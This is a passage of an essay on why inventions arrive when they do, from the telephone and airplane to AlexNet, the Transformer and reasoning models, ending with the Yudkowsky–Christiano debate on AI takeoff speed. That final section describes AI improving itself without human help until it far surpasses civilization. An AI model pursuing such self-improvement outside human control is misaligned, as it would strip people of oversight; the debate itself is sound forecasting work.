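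The computer scientist Sara Hooker generalized the point in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is the best idea. GPUs are a good example of the luck involved. Nvidia developed them for video games and hoped that CUDA would attract scientists who simulated weather or looked for oil. Downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009, and board members worried about a takeover. Neural network researchers used processors developed for games, much as the maser's inventors used equipment developed for radar.

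Neural network hardware needed more than speed to succeed. In the early 1990s LeCun's colleagues made a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations. They eventually dropped it in favor of software on ordinary signal processors, and within two years general-purpose reprogrammable chips could match its speed. LeCun thinks GPUs succeeded because they were cheap, easy to program and already widespread.

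Slow computers explain much of the delay in finding the three tricks, but not all of it. They kept networks shallow, and the sigmoid weakens the signal only 16-fold over two layers, so few people had a reason to look for a fix. But a deep network can be small. Ten layers of 20 units have about 4,000 weights, far fewer than LeCun's network of 1998. Anyone with a workstation in 1990 could have built one, watched it fail to learn and tried other functions. People could have found the tricks about twenty years earlier, though without fast computers and large sets of images the tricks would not have produced AlexNet.

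### The Transformer

A team at Google published the Transformer in June 2017 as a translation system. Earlier systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer reads all the words at once and uses an operation called attention to compute which words are relevant to one another.

For each word, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the word's query with every other word's key and gets a score for each pair. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

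share of word *i* = e^(score *i*) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

Finally, it averages the values, weighting each by its share. Suppose that for the word "its" in "the dog chased its tail", "dog" scores 2, "chased" scores 1 and "tail" scores 0, ignoring the other words. The shares are then about 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the new description of "its" consists mostly of information about the dog. The network learns which queries and keys to produce during training.

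Hardly any of the Transformer's main parts were new in 2017. Researchers had added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014. In December 2015 a team at Microsoft showed how to train very deep networks by letting information skip layers, which the Transformer also does. In 2016 one group used attention without any recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both that system and the Transformer. Another group that year let the words of a single sentence attend to each other, but inside a recurrent network. The Transformer appeared about a year after the last of these parts.

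In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach gives the hardware lottery explanation that the Transformer won because it suited GPUs. A recurrent network needs 500 consecutive steps to read 500 words, which leaves most of a GPU idle. A Transformer makes 250,000 comparisons for the same passage but can make them at the same time.

This is probably part of the reason, but the Transformer also needed less arithmetic for the same result, which is an advantage on any hardware. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that it beat a 2014 recurrent system at English–French translation with 61 times less training compute. OpenAI's earlier estimates put the two published systems at about the same compute, so the size of the reduction depends on which versions are compared.

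The Transformer also didn't require faster chips than those available in 2012. OpenAI estimates that training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. That is about 16 times the compute used for AlexNet, so training it on AlexNet's two GPUs would have taken about three months, if the model had fitted in their memory. A well-equipped laboratory in 2012 could have trained a Transformer in weeks. In this respect the Transformer resembles the laser more than the airplane, because the equipment was good enough several years before anyone had the design.

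### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer, and it has learned to do this usefully by trial and error. Companies start with a large language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article on the news site Transformer, explains the next stage. The model gets problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming. Training rewards it when it is right and adjusts it when it is wrong. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

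Reasoning models combine reinforcement learning with the practice of writing out intermediate steps. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of the main reinforcement learning algorithms in the 1980s. In November 2021, "Show Your Work" reported that language models did better at arithmetic after training on worked examples. Two months later, "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reported that models with more than 100 billion weights needed only a few worked examples in the question, without further training. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in 2024.

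Reinforcement learning probably lacked a model good enough to start from. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. At one in ten, it earns a reward about every ten attempts and can learn from it, but a model with a one-in-a-million chance almost never produces a right answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems therefore requires a minimum level of performance in practice. Only large and expensive models had reached that level by 2022, and the breakthrough came about two years later.

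| System | Gating part | Wait | What came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet, 2009 | 3 years | Data and computing power |
| Transformer, 2017 | Attention within a sentence, 2016 | 1 year | Method |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Large models that can reason in steps, about 2022 | About 2 years | A product of earlier scale |

All three waits are short, partly because thousands of people were working on neural networks by the later dates. The last column varies, so someone could choose an example to argue that a lack of hardware delays progress in AI, or that a lack of ideas does.

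### How fast methods improve

One measure of algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given result. OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows only about 11-fold over the same seven years.

With that saving, the Sun workstation would still have needed about 300 years, but the NEC supercomputer would have needed about eight days. So a team in 1993 with the images and the methods of 2019 could have matched AlexNet on the best hardware of its day.

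But researchers may have needed fast computers to find those methods. OpenAI's figures are mixed evidence for this. The Adam optimizer (2014), now a standard way of adjusting weights, took less than an eighth of AlexNet's compute to demonstrate, and the variational autoencoder (2013), a method for generating images, took about a thousandth. However, one automated search for better network designs trained 12,800 networks and used about 4,000 times AlexNet's compute. The figures leave out the failed experiments behind each published result, so they understate the compute needed for discovery.

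Some methods also save more compute at larger scales. In late 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured the loss. These innovations, together with others from the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. By comparing models of different sizes, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, mostly from the switch from recurrent networks to the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

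Suppose, for example, that the old method needs *C*^1.2 units of compute to match what the new one does with *C*. The new method is then 4 times as efficient at *C* = 1,000 and 63 times as efficient at *C* = 1 billion. A researcher with a small computer might reasonably decide that a 4-fold gain wasn't worth changing everything else.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, nobody can cleanly divide past progress between ideas and compute, because the most valuable idea was worth much less without the compute. Their result also weakens the conclusion that the Transformer could have come in 2012. Somebody could have built one then, but at that scale it would have looked like a modest improvement, and its inventors might have moved on. The large figure is less certain than the small one because it depends on extrapolating from experiments much smaller than the models companies now train.

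### Whether AI needs another new method

The current version of the missing-idea argument is that large language models (LLMs) can't reach human-level AI and that AI needs a "new paradigm". Its supporters disagree about what is missing. LeCun wants systems that learn how the world works by predicting an abstract summary of what they see, without details such as individual pixels. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion. David Silver, who led work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, has raised a similar sum to build systems that learn only from experience, with no human text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects AI to need both deep learning and something else. Brooks, who made the comparison to the Moon, expects a much longer wait than any of them.

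Some founders and heads of leading laboratories partly agree. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says AI has now returned to an age of research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that needing a new paradigm would not make human-level AI distant. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In one common form, the chance of still waiting after another *s* years is

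*t* / (*t* + *s*)

This chance falls to three quarters when *s* = *t*/3 and to one half when *s* = *t*. The Transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25 percent chance within about five years and an even chance within 16.

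The calculation is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a new idea must take decades to arrive, but it is a weak forecast. The result depends on which advances are listed, and Alexander's list skips from 1967 to 2010, omitting the spread of backpropagation in 1986. More importantly, the rule estimates when some advance of a given size will arrive, while human-level AI might need one particular advance, or several. The maser and the transistor, for example, were both major inventions of the same period, but neither could have replaced the other.

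Alexander also thinks a new method would take effect quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and he says most of that time went into building larger models, whereas companies now already have enormous computing power. This is a good point about compute, but he overlooks data. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey makes models that simulate the world, compares today's versions to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These world models need far more first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. A new paradigm might therefore have to wait for data, as neural networks did for ImageNet.

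Recent results favor the view that current methods will go further. METR's measurements show no sign that LLMs have stopped improving at software work. Alternative methods have achieved much less. Unreasonable Labs, a startup that combines LLMs with symbolic reasoning, presented a design for a strong, light and flexible sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists at the news site Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial LLM, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers.

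The skeptics' better evidence concerns how models learn and how they perform on messy tasks. A person can learn to drive in about 50 hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Waymo's self-driving cars have driven more than 200 million miles. In one experiment, researchers trained a Transformer on driving directions in New York until its predictions were nearly perfect, then found that its internal map of the city contained impossible routes. However, that model was small and specialized, and a similar one trained on moves in the board game Othello did form an accurate representation of the board. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed the evidence in July, lists the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting. The best attempts to measure this gap are still unusual, such as having AI models run a real café and shop.

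Neither side has said clearly what would count as a new paradigm. Alexander lists the reasoning methods of 2024 as a landmark on the way to modern LLMs. People who said in 2023 that making language models bigger would not be enough could therefore claim to have been right, but so could people who expected LLMs to keep improving. These methods arrived about a year later, and companies added them to their existing models. Further advances may follow the same pattern, in which case the skeptics could be right that new ideas are needed but wrong about how long they will take.

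Outsiders can't examine the newest systems to settle whether breakthroughs need only new combinations of existing parts. Krizhevsky's team released AlexNet's code, and Google published the Transformer, but the leading laboratories no longer publish the designs of their best models. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. If his group finds one, the public may use it for some time before anyone outside the company knows the design has changed.

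## What comparisons of many inventions show

The delay between an invention and the last part it needed can be long or short, so people can choose examples that suit their argument. The telephone came 45 years after the last physical effect it needed, while the field-effect transistor came only one to three years after the last material it needed. Several people have tallied long lists of inventions to find out what is typical.

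### How much earlier 166 inventions could have come

In his 2026 study, Potter asked Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, how early a skilled team with five years to work could have built each of 190 inventions. As with the airplane, he asked for an earliest plausible date, which assumes some luck, and a straightforward date, which assumes none. He got dates for 166 of the inventions.

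| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date within 50 years of the real one | 64% | 106 of 166 |
| Straightforward date within 50 years of the real one | 90% | 149 of 166 |
| Average gap above 100 years | About 18% | 30 of 166 |
| Straightforward date within 10 years, for inventions after 1900 | 75% | 45 of 60 |

Marginal Revolution concludes that people tend to invent useful technologies quite quickly once they are possible. The straightforward dates support this, since only about 17 of them fall more than 50 years before the invention. The earliest plausible dates support it less, because a skilled and lucky team could have built about 60 of the inventions more than 50 years sooner.

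Luck also accounts for many of the longest gaps. About 30 inventions had an average gap above 100 years, but only about 17 had a straightforward date at least 50 years before the real one. If the average is the mean of the gaps to the earliest plausible and straightforward dates, as it presumably is, then at least 13 inventions had an earliest plausible date more than 150 years before the real one and a straightforward date within 50 years of it. For most of each of these gaps, a team would have needed luck to succeed.

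Technology held inventions back more often than science did, so a missing technology like the airplane's light engine is a more typical obstacle than a missing discovery like nuclear fission. The inventions that appeared longest after they became possible include the stethoscope, general anesthesia and reinforced concrete, followed by canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards. Marginal Revolution raises the question of whether these follow a pattern but does not suggest one. None of the five needs an engine or an electric current.

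Potter published his prompt and Claude's answer for every invention, so anyone who knows an invention's history can check the answer for mistakes. The airplane answer passes this check fairly well, since its date fits Chanute's engine figures. But checking individual answers can't remove the effect of hindsight, because Claude learned from texts that describe how each invention turned out. This bias could make the dates too early, because a solution looks easier once everybody knows it, or too late, because historians tend to explain an invention by whatever happened just before it.

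Potter's choices affect the totals too. He counted working examples even if they weren't useful, so a light bulb that burned out within hours would qualify, which lengthens some of the gaps. He also left out accidental discoveries, whose timing depends most on chance, and so made invention look more orderly than it is.

The list includes only successes, so it omits any device that people could have built since 1900 but still haven't, even though the wait for it is already very long. A list's end date can exclude long waits too. An earlier count by Potter also covered about 190 inventions, all from between 1800 and 1970. If he reused that list, an invention whose last part arrived in 1950 could be on it only if the wait was 20 years or less. Recent waits would then look short even if inventors had not become any quicker. This possibility weakens the result for inventions after 1900.

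### The bicycle and the burden of proof

Crawford's The Roots of Progress examines inventions one at a time and uses the ENIAC as the standard for proving that an invention could not have come earlier. Demand for faster calculation was strong, earlier machines worked but were slow, and one new part explains a measurable improvement. The field-effect transistor also meets this standard, since Shockley's failed attempt led his group to what was missing. The airplane comes close, but Langley's failure makes it harder to credit the engine alone.

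The opposite claim, that an invention could have come much earlier, is harder to prove, as Crawford learned from the bicycle. He first attributed its late arrival to slow improvements in design, materials and manufacturing, and perhaps to the lack of a leisured class to buy it. Readers persuaded him to give more weight to manufacturing, including the bearings that Szabo had pointed out. Bearings matter a great deal in a vehicle powered only by its rider's legs.

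The date of this part is still uncertain. Szabo mentioned ball bearings, but the list of late inventions at The Roots of Progress includes only "brass bearings". A plain brass sleeve around an axle is much older technology than a ball bearing. If the bicycle's forerunner had plain sleeves, the bearings do little to explain the delay.

The list also includes the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, which is a better candidate for an invention that nothing held back. The historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to it before its invention in 1733.

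Crawford later set out a general model in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*. In this model, the wait for an invention begins only when it is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. The length of the wait then depends on demand, the number of people trying, how quickly they hear about each other's work, and whether society disapproves. For example, sailors could not read distant flags until ships carried telescopes, so the wait for flag signals between ships began much later than Crawford had assumed. He had wondered why navies adopted them only in the late 1700s, when the idea seemed simple and navies seemed to have needed it long before.

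Some arithmetic shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose each team working on a problem has a 1 percent chance of solving it in any year. The chance that *n* teams have still not solved it after *t* years is

0.99^(*n* × *t*)

| Teams | Time until an even chance of success | Chance of waiting more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 years | 74% |
| 10 | 7 years | 5% |
| 100 | 8 months | Less than one in a trillion |

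A 30-year wait is therefore ordinary when only one team is trying, but almost impossible with a hundred independent teams. Real teams are not fully independent, because they read the same journals and may make the same mistake, as electrical experts did when they dismissed the telephone.

Crawford now considers a wait of many years normal for recent inventions, several decades for those of the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for earlier ones. This scale allows longer waits than his earlier one, and would make even the telephone's 45 years unremarkable. He also says that the bicycle no longer surprises him and that he can't immediately think of a gap his model fails to explain. A reader objected that the model is hard to prove wrong if any delay can be blamed on social context. The objection is fair unless somebody counts how many people were trying to make each invention,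 which would let the model make predictions that could fail.

### How often two people invent the same thing

Crawford's model predicts simultaneous invention when demand is strong and many able people are free to work. Researchers have collected examples for a century. Ione's encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery* (1999) defines the wider phenomenon as two or more people independently arriving at a similar theory or invention, "often simultaneously", so a rediscovery decades later can also count.

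In 1922 Ogburn and Thomas published a list, drawn from histories of science and technology, of 148 inventions and discoveries made by more than one person. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Ogburn and Thomas set a loose standard. They included the laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel found in 1865 and three botanists found again in 1900. They also credited the flying machine to both the Wrights and Langley, although Langley's full-size machine never flew.

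Lemley (2011) makes the strongest version of the claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, an article on patent law. He writes that almost every significant new technology is invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working independently. He relies on the lists by Ogburn and Thomas and by Merton, and adds that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. According to Written Description (2011), a blog on patent law, he treats penicillin and the photocopier as exceptions.

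None of this evidence supports "almost all". A list of 148 coincidences doesn't show how many inventions had only one inventor. The lawsuits involve only patents worth suing over, and the person sued may have had the idea years after the patent holder.

John Howells and Ron Katznelson checked several of Lemley's examples and found that none was a case of nearly simultaneous invention. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), they point out that lamps by Edison's rivals William Sawyer and Albon Man lasted only a few hours, while Edison's lasted a hundred times longer. The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss entered the field only in May 1906, when he tried to sell the Wrights his motors, although Lemley had described him and the brothers as racing to fly first.

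They are right about the airplane. Their argument that patent law already protects only inventions others couldn't have made is weaker, because it assumes the law works as intended. In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) restated his view as one about "multiple inventors both building on and racing against each other". This view is easier to defend than his original one, but it no longer includes the claim that a second team would have arrived at nearly the same time.

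### Counting with a denominator

To estimate how common simultaneous invention is, researchers need a sample of ideas chosen without regard to whether they were duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that use such samples. One, a 1966 survey, asked 1,947 scientists whether somebody else had already published the result they were working on. Another used a database to which biologists confidentially submit protein structures before publication, so it could identify teams that had solved the same structure independently.

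Potter's earlier count, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started from a Wikipedia list of historically important inventions. For each one, he looked for other people who had described a workable version, made a serious attempt or come close to succeeding. He tried to exclude copying, so he left out Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber, which Hancock made after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He counted Lilienfeld's patent as an earlier description of the transistor, though he thinks nobody could have built the device at the time.

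| What researchers counted | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Scientists' projects, 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patent applications that led to a dispute over who was first | 0.02% |
| US patents that somebody reinvented within a decade | At most about 8% |
| Important inventions, 1800–1970, with more than one success or near-success | 38% (72 of 190) |
| Important inventions, 1800–1970, with any other independent effort | 55% (105 of 190) |

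The figure for scientists' projects is Clancy's estimate. In the survey, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current result, and he doubled this, assuming that the average project was half finished. The figure for disputed patents probably understates independent invention, since it counts only overlaps that the patent office noticed and opened a formal case about.

More people work on problems that obviously matter, which explains much of the difference between ordinary research and Potter's list. In the protein data, structures that several teams had found averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody else finds it in 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, that chance falls to 12 percent. He concludes that someone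 else would usually have found the most important ideas if the first discoverer had not, except those whose importance nobody recognizes beforehand.

Even among important inventions, Potter found no second success or near-success in 118 of 190 cases. But as Ogburn argued, nobody has a reason to reinvent something that is already widely known, so the observed rate of duplicates is lower than the rate at which others would eventually have succeeded. Potter also found that the rate of duplicates changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. He takes this to mean that the ideas behind inventions are often fairly obvious.

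That conclusion is reasonable for ideas that many people are looking for, but isolated communities can miss good ideas for a long time. Clancy quotes Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stumped for 20 years by a problem that didn't depend on any new material or machine. He had asked every American who seemed likely to be able to help. In 1990, as the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

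### What a coincidence says about delay

Simultaneous invention suggests that something recently changed, but it doesn't identify the change. In Lemley's examples, the change can be new demand or new supply. If many people suddenly want online social networks, many inventors will try to build them, and if batteries suddenly become cheaper, many will use them in portable devices. New knowledge can have the same effect. Of the 148 cases on Ogburn and Thomas's list, 27 are mathematical, such as calculus and logarithms, and discoveries of that kind don't require new hardware.

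The telephone illustrates the inference. If its chance of being invented had been the same every year from 1831, the 45-year wait would suggest an annual chance of about 1 in 45, or 2 percent. A second inventor would have had only about a 2 percent chance of appearing within a year of the first. Since Bell and Gray designed their telephones within months of each other, the chance had probably risen shortly before, as one would expect from Western Union's new system. We can therefore infer something from the coincidence about the last few years of the wait, but hardly anything about the decades before.

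### Patents as combinations

Patent records cover far more inventions than any historian could study. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, including one for using superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues analyzed the codes on patents from 1790 to 2010, treating each code as a part and each set of codes as a combination. For example, five patents labeled A, AB, AB, CDE and E contain five parts but only four combinations, because two share the same set.

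Youn and colleagues found that 77 percent of patents had at least two technology codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 percent. Until about 1870, the numbers of codes, combinations and patents grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, while inventors kept producing new combinations at a steady rate. About 60 percent of new patents used a set of codes that had never appeared before, and the rest reused an existing set. The researchers conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

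The patents also support Arthur's view that inventors don't combine parts at random. There are so many possible sets of codes that random choice would hardly ever produce the same one twice, yet 40 percent of patents reuse a set. Many inventors also stay within one field. About half of recent patents with several codes draw them all from a single class, such as one branch of chemistry. In the patent on recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic engineering, 20 of the 24 codes come from the same class.

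This is good evidence that most inventions combine existing kinds of parts, but much weaker evidence that the parts were good enough long before anyone combined them. Youn and colleagues write that a laser requires highly reflective cavities and sufficiently pure materials. A code can record that an invention uses a mirror, but not when mirrors became reflective enough. Similarly, the Wrights' engine and one five times as heavy would presumably get the same code.

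The codes have other limits as tests of the combination claim. They cover only what is new about a patent, so they leave out most of what a device uses. When the patent office introduces a code, it also assigns that code to older patents that used the same technology. A technology that examiners first recognized in 1980 may then appear in the data as early as 1860, which could exaggerate the slowdown in new parts after 1870. A simple count also gives every code the same weight. The transistor and an improved hinge could each add one code, but the transistor made far more new inventions possible.

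### Six inventions side by side

The table applies the waiting-time test to six inventions. The result depends on which part is treated as the gating part, so the table also gives the wait from another possible starting point.

| Invention | Gating part | Wait | Another starting point | Wait from there | What came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 1876 | Induction, 1831 | 45 years | American telegraph, 1844 | 32 years | Idea of a continuous current |
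| Airplane, 1903 | Light engine, late 1880s to 1893 | 10 to 15 years | Light engine, if available by 1880 | 23 years | Control about three axes |
| Chain reaction, 1942 | Fission, 1938 | 4 years | Pure enough uranium oxide, summer 1942 | A few months | Pure graphite and uranium |
| Maser, 1954 | Wartime microwave equipment, about 1945 | 9 years | Feedback common in radio, about 1930 | 24 years | Idea of amplifying with excited molecules in a cavity |
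| Field-effect transistor, 1960 | Clean oxide on silicon, late 1950s | 1 to 3 years | First oxide layer, 1955 | 5 years | Clean oxide on silicon |
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet, 2009 | 3 years | Software for using GPUs, 2006 | 6 years | Large set of images and computing power |

Five of the six waits are 15 years or less. The exception is the telephone, the only one of the six invented before 1900. This agrees with Potter's finding that most inventions after 1900 came soon after they were feasible. But these six are well known partly because people argue about them, so they are not a fair sample and their average wait means little.

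The wait was 9 to 45 years for inventions whose last ingredient was a new idea or method, and 1 to 4 years for those whose last ingredient was a material, data or hardware. This doesn't show that ideas are harder to find than parts, because the test doesn't count the years when an idea like Lilienfeld's can't be used for lack of a part.

In most of these cases, inventors borrowed something from a field with other aims, such as telegraphy, radar, video games or electrode manufacturing. The transistor is an exception, since Bell Laboratories developed the oxide layer in its own transistor research.

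The cases differ most in how many people were working on each invention. For decades hardly anyone worked on the telephone or Lilienfeld's transistor, while several teams worked at the same time on the nuclear chain reaction and on neural networks on GPUs. The 45-year wait for the telephone was far less surprising than the same wait would have been for the chain reaction or for neural networks on GPUs.

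## Whether the decisive step comes suddenly

The waiting-time test measures how long an invention took to arrive, but not how much changed when it did. If AI lacks only one idea, its abilities might jump when somebody finds it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a description of general intelligence as "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI, debated this possibility in September 2021, using the Wright Flyer as one of their examples.

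### The slower airplane that could not exist

Christiano expects a gradual change because he thinks that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, so annual growth would rise from 3 percent to about 19 percent before reaching 100 percent.

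Yudkowsky answers that a slightly worse version of an invention may do almost nothing. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he grants that the Wrights built prototypes before the Flyer but says "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". Similarly, an almost self-sustaining nuclear pile preceded the first working reactor by only about an hour. He expects human-level AI to arrive like the Flyer or the reactor. He thinks Christiano is picturing a settled manufacturing industry, where many small innovations add up to a 10 percent improvement each year.

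Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim about the airplane is right. An 80 percent slower Flyer would have stayed on the ground. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at a fifth of its speed the Flyer's wings, held at the same angle, would have supported a twenty-fifth of its 750 lb, or 30 lb.

The distance flown under power jumped in 1903, but progress was more gradual by other measures. The 1902 glider already had the Flyer's control system, and the Wright brothers did not think they had a practical airplane until 1905.

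Yudkowsky relied more heavily on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 percent of their effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release abilities that evolution had not been improving. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and should find such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzees to a company that forgot to set up a sales department, and concludes that the example deserves little weight. Christiano's reply explains well why evolution might have produced a jump when companies would not. But it assumes that companies can find the necessary change once they want it, which people who believe in a missing idea doubt.

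### Why so few people were building airplanes

A week later, in the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, and that this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on it. He believed that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work and that the prospect of a large reward attracts many people. By the time a field is valuable, those people have already made the easy improvements, so large surprises become rare.

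Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, tried to restate the disagreement in the discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. He guessed that Yudkowsky thought the Wrights knew a secret, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of important information that few people have. On Christiano's view, he suggested, nearly everyone knew roughly where the treasure was and also knew that it would not make them rich. Yudkowsky had not put it that way himself, but his list of breakthroughs that depended on a key insight included the Wrights' work on stability and their wind tunnel. (They had actually given up stability in exchange for control.)

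The history supports part of each account. The Wrights knew something important that others did not, since French builders still lacked three-axis control five years later. The first Flyer was also nearly useless, as Christiano said. But Octave Chanute wrote that engineers stayed away because they thought no motor was light enough. That belief was about whether an airplane could be built, and it doesn't show that they expected a working one to be worth little.

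The two men also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky considered it a sharp break. Christiano tried to measure the break with Elo ratings, which score players by their results against one another. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. DeepMind rated a successor of AlphaGo about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the program about 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years.

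Christiano explained this lead by noting that hardly anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. Yudkowsky objected that after any event, people can find a graph that makes it look predictable. As he remembered it, skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20 percent chance of beating Lee. Christiano took his trend from a 2014 graph, so he had not drawn it to fit the result. But a forecaster in 2014 would also have needed to know that DeepMind was about to spend so much on Go.

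### Flight in 1900 or aviation in 1930

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that they differed over whether human-level AI will be more like an innovation or an industry. In terms of flight, they differed over whether AI today resembles aviation in 1900, when a few enthusiasts were experimenting with gliders, or in 1930, when companies were competing to improve airplanes that already worked. Christiano called deep learning a stereotypical industry whose growth was increasingly predictable. Yudkowsky agreed that people could improve existing systems steadily, but thought those systems lacked a core of general reasoning that somebody still had to find.

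An established industry can also receive a new principle from outside. Frank Whittle patented his turbojet in 1930, when aviation was already a large business. But the jet had to compete with good propeller airplanes, whereas the Wright Flyer had no powered competitor. If AI today is like aviation in 1930, a missing idea could still be important, but it would have to outperform systems that already do a great deal.

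Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about AI that improves itself. Christiano considered how long an AI would need to improve itself, without human help, until it far surpassed human civilization. He guessed that this time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that needed two years would appear about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would finish first. Yudkowsky thought the time could fall much more abruptly. He compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction whose multiplication factor rises from 0.999 to 1.001, crossing the threshold at which the reaction sustains itself.

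Enrico Fermi's team was not surprised when the first nuclear reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, because they could measure how close they were to it. AI researchers have no equivalent measurement, so they could cross a similar threshold unexpectedly.

### What earlier prototypes can tell us

Ajeya Cotra, who had joined the debate, summarized Christiano's view as the claim that new things first appear as poor prototypes and have a large effect only after much more investment. Bensinger then questioned whether the history of prototypes is relevant to AI, replying that physics "doesn't care" what people consider important. He asked what someone in 1800 should have thought if an alien had told them that entirely new physics would one day allow a bomb to destroy a city. The bomb's power would depend on that physics, so the first steam engine and the first telescope would be poor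 guides to it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended a limited use of history. If one technology in 20 has produced a sudden jump, he would start with a probability of about 5 percent for the next one and adjust it as he learned the details. He compared this to being told a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton in her house. We should doubt it at first, but less so after learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. For the bomb, "totally new physics" would similarly be a reason to raise the probability of a sudden jump. Shah saw nothing comparable for AI, because he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network.

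A 5 percent probability that AI will jump means odds of 1 to 19. Raising that to an even chance would take evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI will jump as if it won't.

Bensinger thought humanity itself was such evidence. He argued that people can do particle physics although nothing in their evolutionary past required it, and that general intelligence has already changed the world once. He compared consulting the record of all technologies to standing in a bookstore and worrying that most stores don't sell books. Shah asked why human-level intelligence should be a special point, when nobody expects anything remarkable from the first bridge longer than ten meters.

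Richard Ngo, a third participant, pointed out that we can learn about inventors as well as physics from past inventions, such as how rare great leaps of insight are. That is a better reason to study them than any supposed resemblance between telescopes and minds. But we can learn from this how often to expect a leap, and little about how powerful the result would be.

Shah's method is sound, but his one in 20 was only an illustration. To replace it with a real figure, somebody has to count.

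### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − value the old trend predicted) / yearly improvement before the jump

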